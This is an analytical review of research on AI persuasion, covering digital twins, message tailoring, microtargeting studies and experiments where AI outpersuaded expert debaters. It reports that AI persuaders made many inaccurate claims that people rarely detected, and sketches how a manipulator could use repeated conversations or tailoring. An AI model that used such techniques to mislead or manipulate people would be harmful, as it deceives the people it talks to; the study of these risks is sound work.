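*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twins can stand in for people in experiments. It used 12 comparisons from the Twin-2K-500 data, each between two versions of a task. The framing comparison, for example, presented the same outcomes as gains in one version and as losses in the other. Human answers differed between the two versions by 0.76 standard deviations, and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins would look successful if judged only by averages.

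The researchers then subtracted each version's average and checked whether the twins predicted who had answered higher or lower than others who saw the same version. For framing, the correlation was 0.003. The median over the comparisons was 0.028, and only two exceeded 0.10. The highest, 0.26, came from a task on how people weigh proportions against totals, in which the twins predicted the average effect in the wrong direction. Predicting how people in general react to a change of wording therefore appears to be a separate skill from predicting how one person differs from the rest.

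Wang and colleagues also calculated how many human participants the twins could replace. If twins' answers correlate with people's at ρ, even an unlimited supply of twins can reduce the variance of a study's estimate by no more than about ρ². At a correlation of 0.26, this limit is 6.7%, so a researcher would still need about 93 of every 100 participants. At the median correlation, the twins would replace fewer than one participant in a thousand. When Wang and colleagues simulated studies with only 90% of the planned participants, the twins did not make up the shortfall in any of 500 attempts at each comparison.

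### Is the weakness in the models, the data or the people?

A digital twin could fail to predict a person's answers because the model makes poor use of its data about that person, because the data leave out what matters, or because the person's answers are partly random. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

Newer models have improved predictions only a little when given the same data. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the Twin-2K-500 answers. The best correlation from any setup was 0.232, from ordinary GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off. Wang and colleagues tested six models on what Democrats and Republicans think of each other, where knowing a person's party should help. The average correlation rose from 0.190 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 with GPT-5.4,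 but fell slightly between two versions of Qwen.

Park and colleagues found that their data contained more predictive information than one of the strongest current models had extracted. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' data and answers to the same survey questions, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same interviews and surveys but no such training, reached 72.8%. A set of decision trees, a much older kind of program, reached 72.6% after being trained on other people's answers. When the researchers trained Qwen on demographic facts alone, its accuracy was only 62.2%, so the higher accuracy still depended on the richer data.

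A manipulator could do the same with people's recorded reactions to a message, though this would help less with a message nobody had seen before.

Some of the twins' mistakes clearly come from the models. In one classic experiment, people's estimates of the number of African countries shift towards a number that the researcher mentions first. Zhang and Ma found that 99.95% of the twins built on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54. When asked about a vaccine, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused it, depending on the model, compared with about 45% of people in typical studies. A language model has trouble responding as if it lacked a piece of knowledge, or as if it were more frightened than the evidence warrants. Peng and colleagues also saw the opposite error. Their twins strongly preferred default options in a famous experiment on the subject, but not in a new experiment that tested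 the same thing, probably because the famous result was in the model's training data.

Adding more data of the same kind brings diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In the German survey, the last quarter of the questions added almost nothing to the average correlation. The relevance of the data matters more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to a personality questionnaire, using only the part of a person's record closely related to personality worked nearly as well as using the whole record.

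Data about the moment when a person answers have been tested less thoroughly. Using surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic, Zhang and Ma gave twins the date or a description of what was happening at the time. This changed accuracy by half a percentage point or less for three of the four models. But news that reaches everybody does little to explain why two people answered differently that week. A better test would give each twin a record of how its person had slept and whom they had argued with.

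People's inconsistency explains some of the gap, but not most of it. Park and colleagues estimated that removing random error from both the twins' answers and the people's answers would raise the correlation on the General Social Survey from 0.64 to 0.74. Squaring 0.74 gives 0.55, so the twins missed nearly half of the stable differences between people. The twins in the mega-study missed even more. If its outcomes had a reliability of only 0.3, which is very poor, an error-free predictor could have reached a correlation of 0.55, but the twins averaged 0.20.

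The mega-study's data are public, so somebody could repeat the training experiment on them by training a model on most participants' answers to the 164 new outcomes and testing how well it predicts everyone else's. A high correlation would show that the 500 earlier answers contained the information and that the language models had failed to use it. A low correlation would be harder to interpret, because the studies averaged only about 700 participants each, which may be too few to learn from.

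Retesting people at different intervals would help separate missing data from randomness. If someone's answers agree after an hour but not after two weeks, something about the person or their circumstances has probably changed, and a twin with up-to-date information might have predicted the new answers. If the answers disagree after an hour, the difference is closer to noise. Researchers would have to vary the wording, since people may otherwise repeat the answers they remember giving.

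Passing all these tests would show only that a twin can answer questionnaires and complete tasks as the person would. *Identity from the Outside* calls this a narrow part of imitating someone, because it doesn't involve live interaction, judges who know the person well, or change over time. The relevant test for tailoring would be whether a twin could forecast the results of repeated trials like those with the two leaflets.

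## Does tailoring a message to one person make it more persuasive?

If a digital twin of Ann could partly predict which of several messages would persuade her most, a persuader could send her that message instead of the one everyone else gets. The gain depends on how much the messages differ in their effect on her, how well the twin predicts those differences, and how many messages there are to choose from.

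### A formula for the gain

Take k messages that are equally persuasive on average. Individual people depart from that average because of the person-by-message interaction. Let σ be the standard deviation of these departures, in percentage points, and let r be the correlation between the AI's predictions of them and the real ones. An AI that sends each person the message with the best prediction gains, on average,

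*gain = r × σ × m(k)*

compared with sending everyone the same message. Here m(k) is the average value of the highest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

With everything measured in standard deviations, the real departure is rP + √(1 − r²)·Z, where P is the AI's prediction and Z is an error unrelated to it. The AI picks the message with the highest P, which averages m(k). Its choice doesn't depend on the errors, so the error on the chosen message averages zero. The real departure therefore averages r × m(k) standard deviations, or r × σ × m(k) points.

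The table gives the gain in percentage points if σ is 3.

| Messages to choose from | m(k) | Gain at r = 0.2 | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 14.6 |

Each additional message adds less to the gain. Going from ten messages to a thousand only doubles it, whereas raising r from 0.2 to 1 multiplies it by five. So a language model's ability to write a million versions of an appeal adds little unless the model can also predict which version suits each person. The twins in the Columbia mega-study predicted people's responses with an average correlation of about 0.2, but that figure includes how well they predicted people's general tendencies. The r in this formula measures only how well one can predict which message suits which person, so it is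 probably lower.

Nobody knows σ for individuals, because nobody can observe the effect of a message on one person. The effects that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck measured for political advertisements had a standard deviation equivalent to 1.75 percentage points. That makes a σ of 3 look high, but their figure describes variation between experiments, and individuals could differ more. If σ were 10, choosing from a thousand messages would gain 6.5 points at r = 0.2 and 32 points at r = 1. Tailoring would therefore be very powerful only if people's reactions differed a lot and the AI could predict most of the difference.

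### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the departures for different messages are independent. A thousand rewordings of the cost leaflet would violate it, because someone who dislikes one will probably dislike them all. If the departures correlate at 0.75, only a quarter of their variance distinguishes one message from another, so the gain falls by half.

It also assumes that the departures follow a bell curve, so that extreme reactions are very rare. Sohl-Dickstein's fear that someone could aim a message at his particular brain implies a different pattern, in which most messages have no effect on a person and a few have a very large one. If each message had one chance in 1,000 of moving a given person by 50 points and otherwise had no effect, the average effect would be 0.05 points and σ would be only about 1.6. For 1,000 messages and perfect prediction, the formula gives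 a gain of 5 points. But at least one of those messages would move about 63% of people by 50 points, so the real average gain would be about 32 points.

An ordinary experiment would probably not detect such a pattern, because every message would appear to have almost no effect. There is no particular reason to think people have weak spots like this, and to exploit them, an AI would have to predict extremely rare reactions.

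### Adverts matched to personality

Interest in tailoring grew after the votes for Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts that Alexander Nix, the chief executive of the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, claimed his company had swayed voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company stood to benefit from that claim. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) provided better evidence in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. They ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people.

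Facebook did not let advertisers choose an audience by personality, so the researchers used likes instead. They searched a database of users who had taken a personality test for the likes that went with the highest and lowest scores on a trait. Liking "Stargate" or "Computers", for example, suggested introversion. In the first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, women whose likes suggested introversion or extraversion saw an advert written either for introverts or for extraverts. For the second campaign, which promoted a crossword app, they did the same with openness to experience.

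Women in the beauty campaign were 1.54 times as likely to buy something after seeing an advert that matched their personality, but no more likely to click on it. For the crossword app, a matching advert raised the odds of a click by 38% and of an install by 31%. The researchers published the numbers for every combination of advert and audience, so we can work out how often each one succeeded.

| Audience | Advert written for them | Advert written for the opposite type |
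|---|---|---|
| Introverts (purchases per million reached) | 159 | 81 |
| Extraverts (purchases per million reached) | 144 | 114 |
| Low openness (installs per 10,000 reached) | 96 | 41 |
| High openness (installs per 10,000 reached) | 48 | 54 |

The purchase rates are tiny, and the effect of matching is far from control over any individual. In the beauty campaign, a matching advert instead of a mismatched one produced about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women. This was still useful to the retailer, which paid about £8 in advertising per purchase with matching adverts and between £10 and £16 with mismatched ones.

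The 54% figure also overstates the benefit of tailoring, because it compares tailored adverts with mismatched ones, which no sensible advertiser would send deliberately. A retailer that couldn't measure personality would send everyone the advert that worked better overall, which here was the one for introverts. With equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, that would have produced about 136 purchases per million, compared with 151 from tailoring. Tailoring therefore increased purchases by 11%, and with so few purchases even this could be due to chance. In the crossword campaign, tailoring gained nothing over showing everyone the advert for people low in openness, which did at least as well as the other advert with both audiences.

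The third campaign did compare a tailored advert with the company's ordinary one. It promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were introverted on average. The ordinary advert promised "intense action", while the tailored advert began "Phew! Hard day?" and offered a puzzle to wind down with. The tailored advert raised the installation rate from 0.32% to 0.37%. The main comparison involved only one audience, though, so the tailored advert may have done better partly because it would appeal more to anyone. Matz and colleagues say that a further analysis makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation.

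### Did Facebook choose who saw which advert?

Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected in 2018 that the campaigns were not randomised experiments. Facebook's software shows each advert to the people it predicts will respond, so two adverts aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people within it.

This could make one advert look more effective even if both were equally persuasive. Suppose frequent shoppers make 500 purchases per million whichever advert they see, and everyone else makes 100. If the software shows the first advert to a group in which 30% are frequent shoppers, and the second to a group in which only 10% are, the first will produce 220 purchases per million and the second 140. The first advert would then look 57% better, which is about the size of the effect in the beauty campaign.

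In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers agreed that Facebook's software could distort field studies in general, but thought it very unlikely to explain their results. Their best argument is that each advert in the beauty campaign did better with the audience it was designed for, whereas software that favoured one advert would have made it look better with both audiences. To produce the pattern they found, the software would have had to favour different adverts in the two audiences. This is less likely but still possible, because the software adjusts separately to each combination of advert and audience.

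*The A-B Test Deception* explains that advertising platforms still deliver each advert to its own optimised mix of users, even in tests that they offer as experiments. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) advises advertisers to keep using these tests to find out which advert will perform best on the same platform with the same settings, but not to treat the difference in results as the effect of the advert itself. A manipulator who buys adverts would not need to know whether success came from the words or from the platform's choice of readers, but anyone using the results to estimate how far words can be tailored to a person would have to separate the two.

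In a separate critique, Sharp and colleagues attributed the successes to better adverts rather than better targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected this in *Reply to Sharp et al*. The crossword figures partly support Sharp's view, since one advert did at least as well as the other with everybody, but the beauty campaign is harder to explain that way.

### Choosing among political messages

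Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because researchers randomly assign who sees which message. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues first tested a set of political adverts on one group of people. They then used machine learning to choose an advert for each new person, and compared this with choosing adverts at random and with showing everyone the advert that had done best on average. The second comparison is the right one for measuring what tailoring adds.

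When all the adverts concerned the same policy, choosing an advert for each person was on average at least 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single advert. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies studied, and it was smaller when the program chose which policy to talk about. Political adverts usually have small effects, so a 70% advantage can be very small in absolute terms. If the best single advert moved opinion by 3 points, a tailored choice would move it by about 5.

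Choosing an advert based on several characteristics of a person was not detectably more persuasive than using a single useful one, such as their party. This weakens the idea that tailoring works through deep knowledge of the individual, at least when the choice is between a limited number of ready-made adverts.

A language model can write a new message for each person. In a study of more than 8,000 people, *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 personal details of participants and had it write political messages for them in real time. The messages were persuasive, but overall the tailored ones were not detectably more persuasive than untailored ones by the same model.

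### Evidence in favour of AI tailoring

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported results more favourable to tailoring. In seven small experiments with 1,788 participants in total, messages that ChatGPT tailored to a psychological profile were more influential than its non-personalised messages. The profiles included personality traits and political ideology, and the messages ranged from product adverts to appeals about the climate.

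Much of this evidence consists of people's ratings of how persuasive a message is. In the donation experiments described below, the correlations between such ratings and the amounts people gave to each charity were only 0.34 and 0.38.

Political adverts matched to a person's personality seem to keep some advantage even when people know they are being targeted. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a pop-up warning alongside the advert, and the matched adverts still did better than the others. The finding doesn't establish how large the advantage was to begin with.

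### The 81% figure

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), participants debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. The odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 with these facts than when they debated a human without them. This is the most widely repeated number in this literature.

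The comparison both replaces a human with an AI and adds personal information, so it can't show how much the information contributed. In debates where GPT-4 had no information about the participant beforehand, an earlier version of the study found that its advantage over humans was about 21%, which was not reliably different from zero. Dividing 1.81 by 1.21 suggests that the personal information raised the odds by about 50%. This estimate is very uncertain. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists only 300 participants for each of the study's two comparisons between GPT-4 and humans.

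An 81% increase in odds is also smaller than it sounds. If GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in half of the cases where they differed, which is odds of 1 to 1. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%. The study's other figure, that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, is therefore the same result in another form. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64.4% of the people it talked to.

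Later papers sometimes get these details wrong. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first describe the 81.2% correctly as a comparison with a human who lacked personal data, but when they plan the size of their own experiment, they treat it as an increase in the probability of persuasion due to personalisation. The figure is an increase in odds, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 64%. An 81% increase in the probability itself would raise it to about 91%.

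Their own results were much less dramatic. They asked 835 Americans for their views on ten political issues before and after reading a text on each. The texts GPT-4 tailored to each participant's profile changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. The experiment had no untailored GPT-4 texts, so it doesn't measure the effect of tailoring directly, but it does show that a model as capable as the one in the debates can tailor its messages and still fail to persuade.

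### Tailoring in a very large experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared conversations in which the AI did and did not use information about the participant. With almost 77,000 participants, the study was big enough to detect small effects. Tailoring added only about 0.4 percentage points on average. Training and instructing the models differently had a much larger effect.

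This is the best evidence that tailoring by present systems adds little to political persuasion. Its implications for better systems are less clear, because a gain of 0.4 points is consistent with several explanations under the formula. As a rough illustration, if the AI chooses between ten approaches, r × σ is about 0.28. People's reactions could differ by 3 points (σ) while the AI predicts them with a correlation of 0.09 (r), or they could differ by 10 points with a correlation of 0.03. A perfect predictor would gain 4.6 points in the first case and 15 in the second.

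A small gain today is therefore consistent with either a low or a high limit on what an AI with better predictions could gain. To find out which, researchers would have to estimate σ separately, for instance with the repeated trials Senn recommends for medicine.

### Donations and false tailoring

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) used donations to test whether tailoring affects what people do. They showed Americans six short social media posts, each asking for money for a different cancer charity. Participants could keep a bonus of ten cents or give some or all of it away. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and humans wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and others were falsely tailored, meaning they were written for someone with the opposite traits. For example, an older,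 religious, conservative man might see a post written for a young, secular, left-wing woman.

In the first study, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, each tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, each generic post 11.1%, and each falsely tailored post 11.0%. Tailored posts therefore received about 23% more than generic ones, but the difference was about a quarter of a cent per post, and with stakes that low we can infer little about larger sacrifices.

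GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies, so better AI writing can't explain why tailoring worked only in the second. Behavioural scientists and students wrote the human posts for the first study, while ordinary Americans wrote those for the second and tailored them to people like themselves. That may have made the human tailoring more convincing, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the gains from AI and human tailoring, so chance could also explain the result.

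Participants' ratings of GPT-4.5's posts were more consistent. On a seven-point scale in the second study, they rated its generic posts at 4.94, its tailored posts at 4.93 and its falsely tailored posts at 4.55. Correct tailoring therefore made almost no difference, but false tailoring lowered the ratings. If this pattern is common, an AI that has to guess what someone is like could lose more from wrong guesses than it gains from right ones. However, the falsely tailored posts could be wrong about all four characteristics at once, and an AI would usually get fewer of them wrong.

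Adverts for an imaginary phone gave equally mixed results. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write a one-line advert for people high in openness and another for people high in neuroticism. After seeing the openness advert, people high in openness rated their intention to buy the phone at 4.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.69 among other people. The neuroticism advert got a lower rating from people high in neuroticism (3.77) than from other people (4.15), though that difference could be due to chance.

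These comparisons are between different people who saw the same advert, and the experiment included no generic advert. People who are open to new experiences may be keener on new phones whatever the advert says, which would not be a benefit of tailoring. The researchers' next experiment dropped tailoring and compared AI adverts with human ones that used the same broad appeals, such as expert endorsement. Participants preferred the AI's adverts 59% of the time, so an AI may gain more from writing better adverts for everyone than from writing a different one for each person.

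### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare tailoring with. A message that suits someone will look good beside one written for their opposite, as in the beauty campaign, and less good beside a generic message. How good the generic message is also matters. The formula at the start of this section assumed that all the messages were equally persuasive on average, but usually some are better than others. Let τ be the standard deviation of their average effects. A persuader who knows these averages can gain τ × m(k) without tailoring anything, simply by sending everyone the best message. The additional gain from tailoring is

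*m(k) × (√(τ² + r²σ²) − τ)*

because the AI now chooses on the strength of the average effect and the predicted departure together, and their variances add.

With ten messages and both σ and τ equal to 3 points, sending everyone the best message gains 4.6 points over a message picked at random. Tailoring at r = 0.2 adds only 0.09 points to that, a tenth of what it would add if all ten messages were equally persuasive on average. Even perfect prediction would add only 1.9 points. A weak prediction seldom gives the AI a good reason to depart from a message that works well on most people. This may be why tailoring added only modestly to a well-written generic message in an experiment by Argyle that Meguellati and colleagues describe. Better AI writing could also make tailoring less valuable, if a stronger model finds arguments that persuade nearly everyone.

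The AI also had little information about people in most of these experiments. Caffier and colleagues sorted participants into 24 groups. If all American adults were divided the same way, the average group would contain more than ten million people, so the messages were barely tailored to individuals. In 2017, Matz and colleagues inferred each person's personality from a single Facebook like, and argued that their results were therefore conservative. The formula partly supports this, because the gain rises in proportion to r. But even a perfect measure of personality would predict only the part of a person's reaction that depends on personality.

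None of these experiments gave an AI a record of how each participant had reacted to earlier messages. Their results mostly concern tailoring from demographic facts and broad traits, so they don't set an upper limit on how persuasive tailoring from richer data could be. An AI might do much better if it knew, for example, that Ann had ignored three appeals to her sense of duty and responded to one about saving time.

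Even without a profile, GPT-4 could learn about the people it debated from their replies. If a participant wrote that she opposed a policy because of its cost, the supposedly untailored version could respond to that concern. Comparing it with a version that started with a profile therefore measures the value of knowing a few facts in advance, not the value of treating people as individuals, which both versions could do once the conversation began.

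## How far can an AI move a person by conversation?

In a conversation, a persuader can answer objections and keep offering arguments for as long as the other person stays. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans do this, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Clark summarised the results in June 2026, but the researchers have since revised some figures and followed up with the participants to see how long the effects lasted.

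### AI against expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, paid online participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. Software then randomly paired each participant with a human or an AI, without telling them which, and the two exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards the participants rated the position again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

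The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information. In the first two experiments, they shifted attitudes by an average of 13.9 percentage points. The table shows how the human persuaders did across all three experiments.

| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | Average shift (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online workers with no preparation | 4.7 |
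| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | The best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition | 8.3 |
| 43 coached debaters | The same debaters after about eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

In the first experiment, the AI systems beat the elite debaters by 6.0 points. Pooling all three experiments reduces the gap to 4.6 points, which is still far too large to be due to chance.

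The debaters chose the ten policies themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of research. The best performer in each group except the random laypeople won £1,000. The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the participant, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After using it, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but any gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

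Averages can hide exceptional individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average, and the highest was 9.9 points. This is partly because the statistical model pulled each estimate towards the group's average, since persuaders averaged only 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on the group, which is too few for a precise estimate. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 persuaders scored significantly above the AI, but about 16 would have done so by chance if all of them had really been as good as the AI.

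Of the participants who initially opposed the position, just under half (48%) supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Some of them needed only a small change of opinion to switch, since a person who starts at 45 on the scale crosses the midpoint after moving six points.

### Speed mattered more than insight

The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers tested AI systems that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

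This is useful evidence about whether the AI succeeded by understanding people. The slowed AI could still read and respond to every reply, so it kept whatever insight it had into the participant, though it had fewer words in which to use it. If superior insight had been the main reason for its success, it should have kept some of its lead. Instead, it only tied with the coached debaters, even though it had more exchanges with each participant (6.4 compared with 4.7).

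Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the number of factual claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. These are group averages, so the figure doesn't explain why one participant moved further than another. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders. But slowing the AI also gave participants more time to think of objections, so the study didn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

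Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

The researchers also divided participants in 14 ways, using demographic, political and psychological characteristics, and the AI was reliably more persuasive than the humans in 45 of the 49 resulting subgroups. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position, perhaps because they had more room to move, and slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue. So the AI could be more persuasive than humans with most kinds of people without first finding out which kind it was talking to. As with Coppock's experiments, similar averages across groups don't show that the individuals within them responded alike.

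Making many claims could substitute for knowing the person. Hackenburg and colleagues consider the explanation that a participant given more claims is more likely to come across the argument they are most receptive to. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of mattering to Ann. Twelve claims then have a 46% chance of including at least one that does, and 37 have an 85% chance. If this explanation is right, people do respond differently to the same arguments, but an AI that can make 37 claims in a quarter of an hour has little need to predict which ones will work. The experiments can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as people taking a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

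People can only read so much, which limits this advantage. The AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes roughly eight minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. Persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Tripling the claims from 12 to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, so tripling them again might add about four more. But participants would then need 24 minutes to read the messages, and few people would do that unpaid. A more intelligent AI couldn't make people read much faster, so it would have to make each claim more persuasive.

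### Persuading people to give money

In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured donations, because people can change their opinions without giving anything up. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and a third group had a non-political chat.

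The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the third group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. In the earlier version that Clark quoted, the difference was 10.8 points and the AI was "nearly 3x" as effective. In the revised figures, the AI is more than three times as effective, but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

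Much of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. It persuaded only about six more people in every hundred to give, but its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average.

The AI's speed might not help as much with actions as with opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. For the donation experiment, they instead told the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

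The experiment shows that AI can beat professionals at changing both what people think and what they do. But many people give to charity without much persuasion, and these participants were giving away part of a pound they had just received. We can't infer from this how many of them an AI could persuade to hand over their savings.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, the researchers invited the participants back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the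 participants gave.

Most of the loss in persuasive effect probably happens early. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. If it had kept fading at that rate, only about 1% would have remained after five months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% remained after a median of ten months. The two studies used different conversations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the effect lasts much longer than the rest.

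Because the effects of persuasion fade, it is hard to change how someone votes next year with one conversation today. Fading protects people much less from a manipulator who wants a single act that can't be undone, such as a bank transfer, because the effect only has to last until the victim sends the money.

A manipulator could also repeat the conversation. Suppose each conversation adds 12.9 points and 80% of the accumulated effect survives each week (roughly 40% after a month). The total effect just after each conversation would then level off at 12.9/(1 − *s*) points, where *s* is the share that survives until the next conversation. This is about 21 points with monthly conversations and about 65 with weekly ones.

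The second figure would amount to near-total control over most people's opinions on the issue, but it holds only if the tenth conversation works as well as the first. It almost certainly wouldn't, because the person would already have heard the best arguments. The telephone customers that Ebbes and colleagues studied also responded less to commercial offers as they received more. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. Measuring that effect would matter more to the manipulation debate than another comparison of single conversations.

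### Is there anything people can't be talked into?

Some people, including the economist Bryan Caplan, doubt that any persuader, however intelligent, could get past certain limits. Caplan reportedly claimed that no ten words could make him kill himself. The 80,000 Hours podcast introduced him as sceptical that AI will bring extreme, rapid change.

The claim is plausible, whether or not he put it that way, and it is a serious problem for the view that an AI could get anybody to do anything. A persuader who does well on an open question may have almost no effect on a settled one. An 81% increase in odds, as in the GPT-4 debates, would raise agreement from 50% to 64%. But if only one person in 1,000 would agree to an act without persuasion, the same increase would raise that to fewer than two in 1,000.

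But ten words is a very short message, and people resist few acts more strongly than suicide, so the claim doesn't rule out persuading people to do less extreme things or persuading them over a longer period. In March 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate religious group killed themselves, believing they would leave Earth for a higher existence. Some had belonged to the group for about twenty years. No stranger could have talked them into it in one conversation, but years of communication and isolation from their families led them to do it.

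Cults aren't evidence that an AI could persuade everyone by conversation. Many people who joined Heaven's Gate later left, and most who heard its message never joined. The leaders also controlled where members lived and whom they saw. A chatbot has much less control over its user, who can close the window.

### Did people evolve to resist persuasion?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. If our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, speakers would have exploited them until listening no longer benefited them. Since people still listen to each other, Mercier concludes that they must have evolved ways to check what they hear, such as comparing it with what they already believe and judging whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning.

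He also argues that interfering with these checks makes people more stubborn, because by default they reject whatever conflicts with their beliefs. During the Korean War, Chinese captors tried to convert American prisoners to communism. Only 21 of the more than 4,000 survivors refused to go home.

The 2026 experiments partly fit this account. Participants moved furthest when they heard the most reasons, as we would expect of people who respond to arguments. But they were very poor at telling when the reasons were false. Mercier could reply that most of them knew too little about British policy to check the claims, and that little depended on getting the answer right. People know much more about their own money, health and families. If he is right, the AI's advantage should shrink when the stakes are high and people know the subject well, but the experiments didn't test this.

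A related argument is that people also evolved to persuade, because winning others over helped our ancestors find allies and mates. Proving theorems gave them no such advantage, so AI may have much more room to surpass humans in mathematics than in persuasion.

The slowed AI may have tied with the coached debaters because expert humans are already close to the best possible at that speed, or because these particular models happened to be about as good as the debaters. Chess programs were roughly level with the world champion for several years around 2000, and then became far stronger than human players. Testing stronger models under the same restrictions would help show which explanation is right.

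Training an AI to be more persuasive may also be harder than training it to be better at mathematics. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but a developer may have to wait months to learn whether an AI has changed how someone lives. Brief changes of opinion are easier to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues have kept most of their transcripts private, partly because someone could use conversations labelled by outcome to train more persuasive models.

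### Why no human persuades everyone

Even the most successful politicians and preachers fail with most people. This may mean that there is little skill in persuasion to acquire, and that famous persuaders mostly had the right message at the right time.

The experiments' results for human persuaders give this some support. Elite debaters moved people less than twice as far as random online workers did, and within each group the standard deviation between persuaders was only about 0.7 points. In chess, by contrast, a champion almost always beats a casual player. But the AI wrote faster than any human can, which let it move people much further than the best human persuaders did. The small differences between humans therefore don't show that they were near the limit of persuasion.

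Another reply is that different persuaders succeed with different people, so an AI that combined all their skills might succeed with nearly everyone. Suppose 20 persuaders can each win over a tenth of the population, and susceptibility to each is independent of susceptibility to the others. Then 88% of people are susceptible to at least one of them. But if mostly the same people fall for all 20, the total could be little more than 10%.

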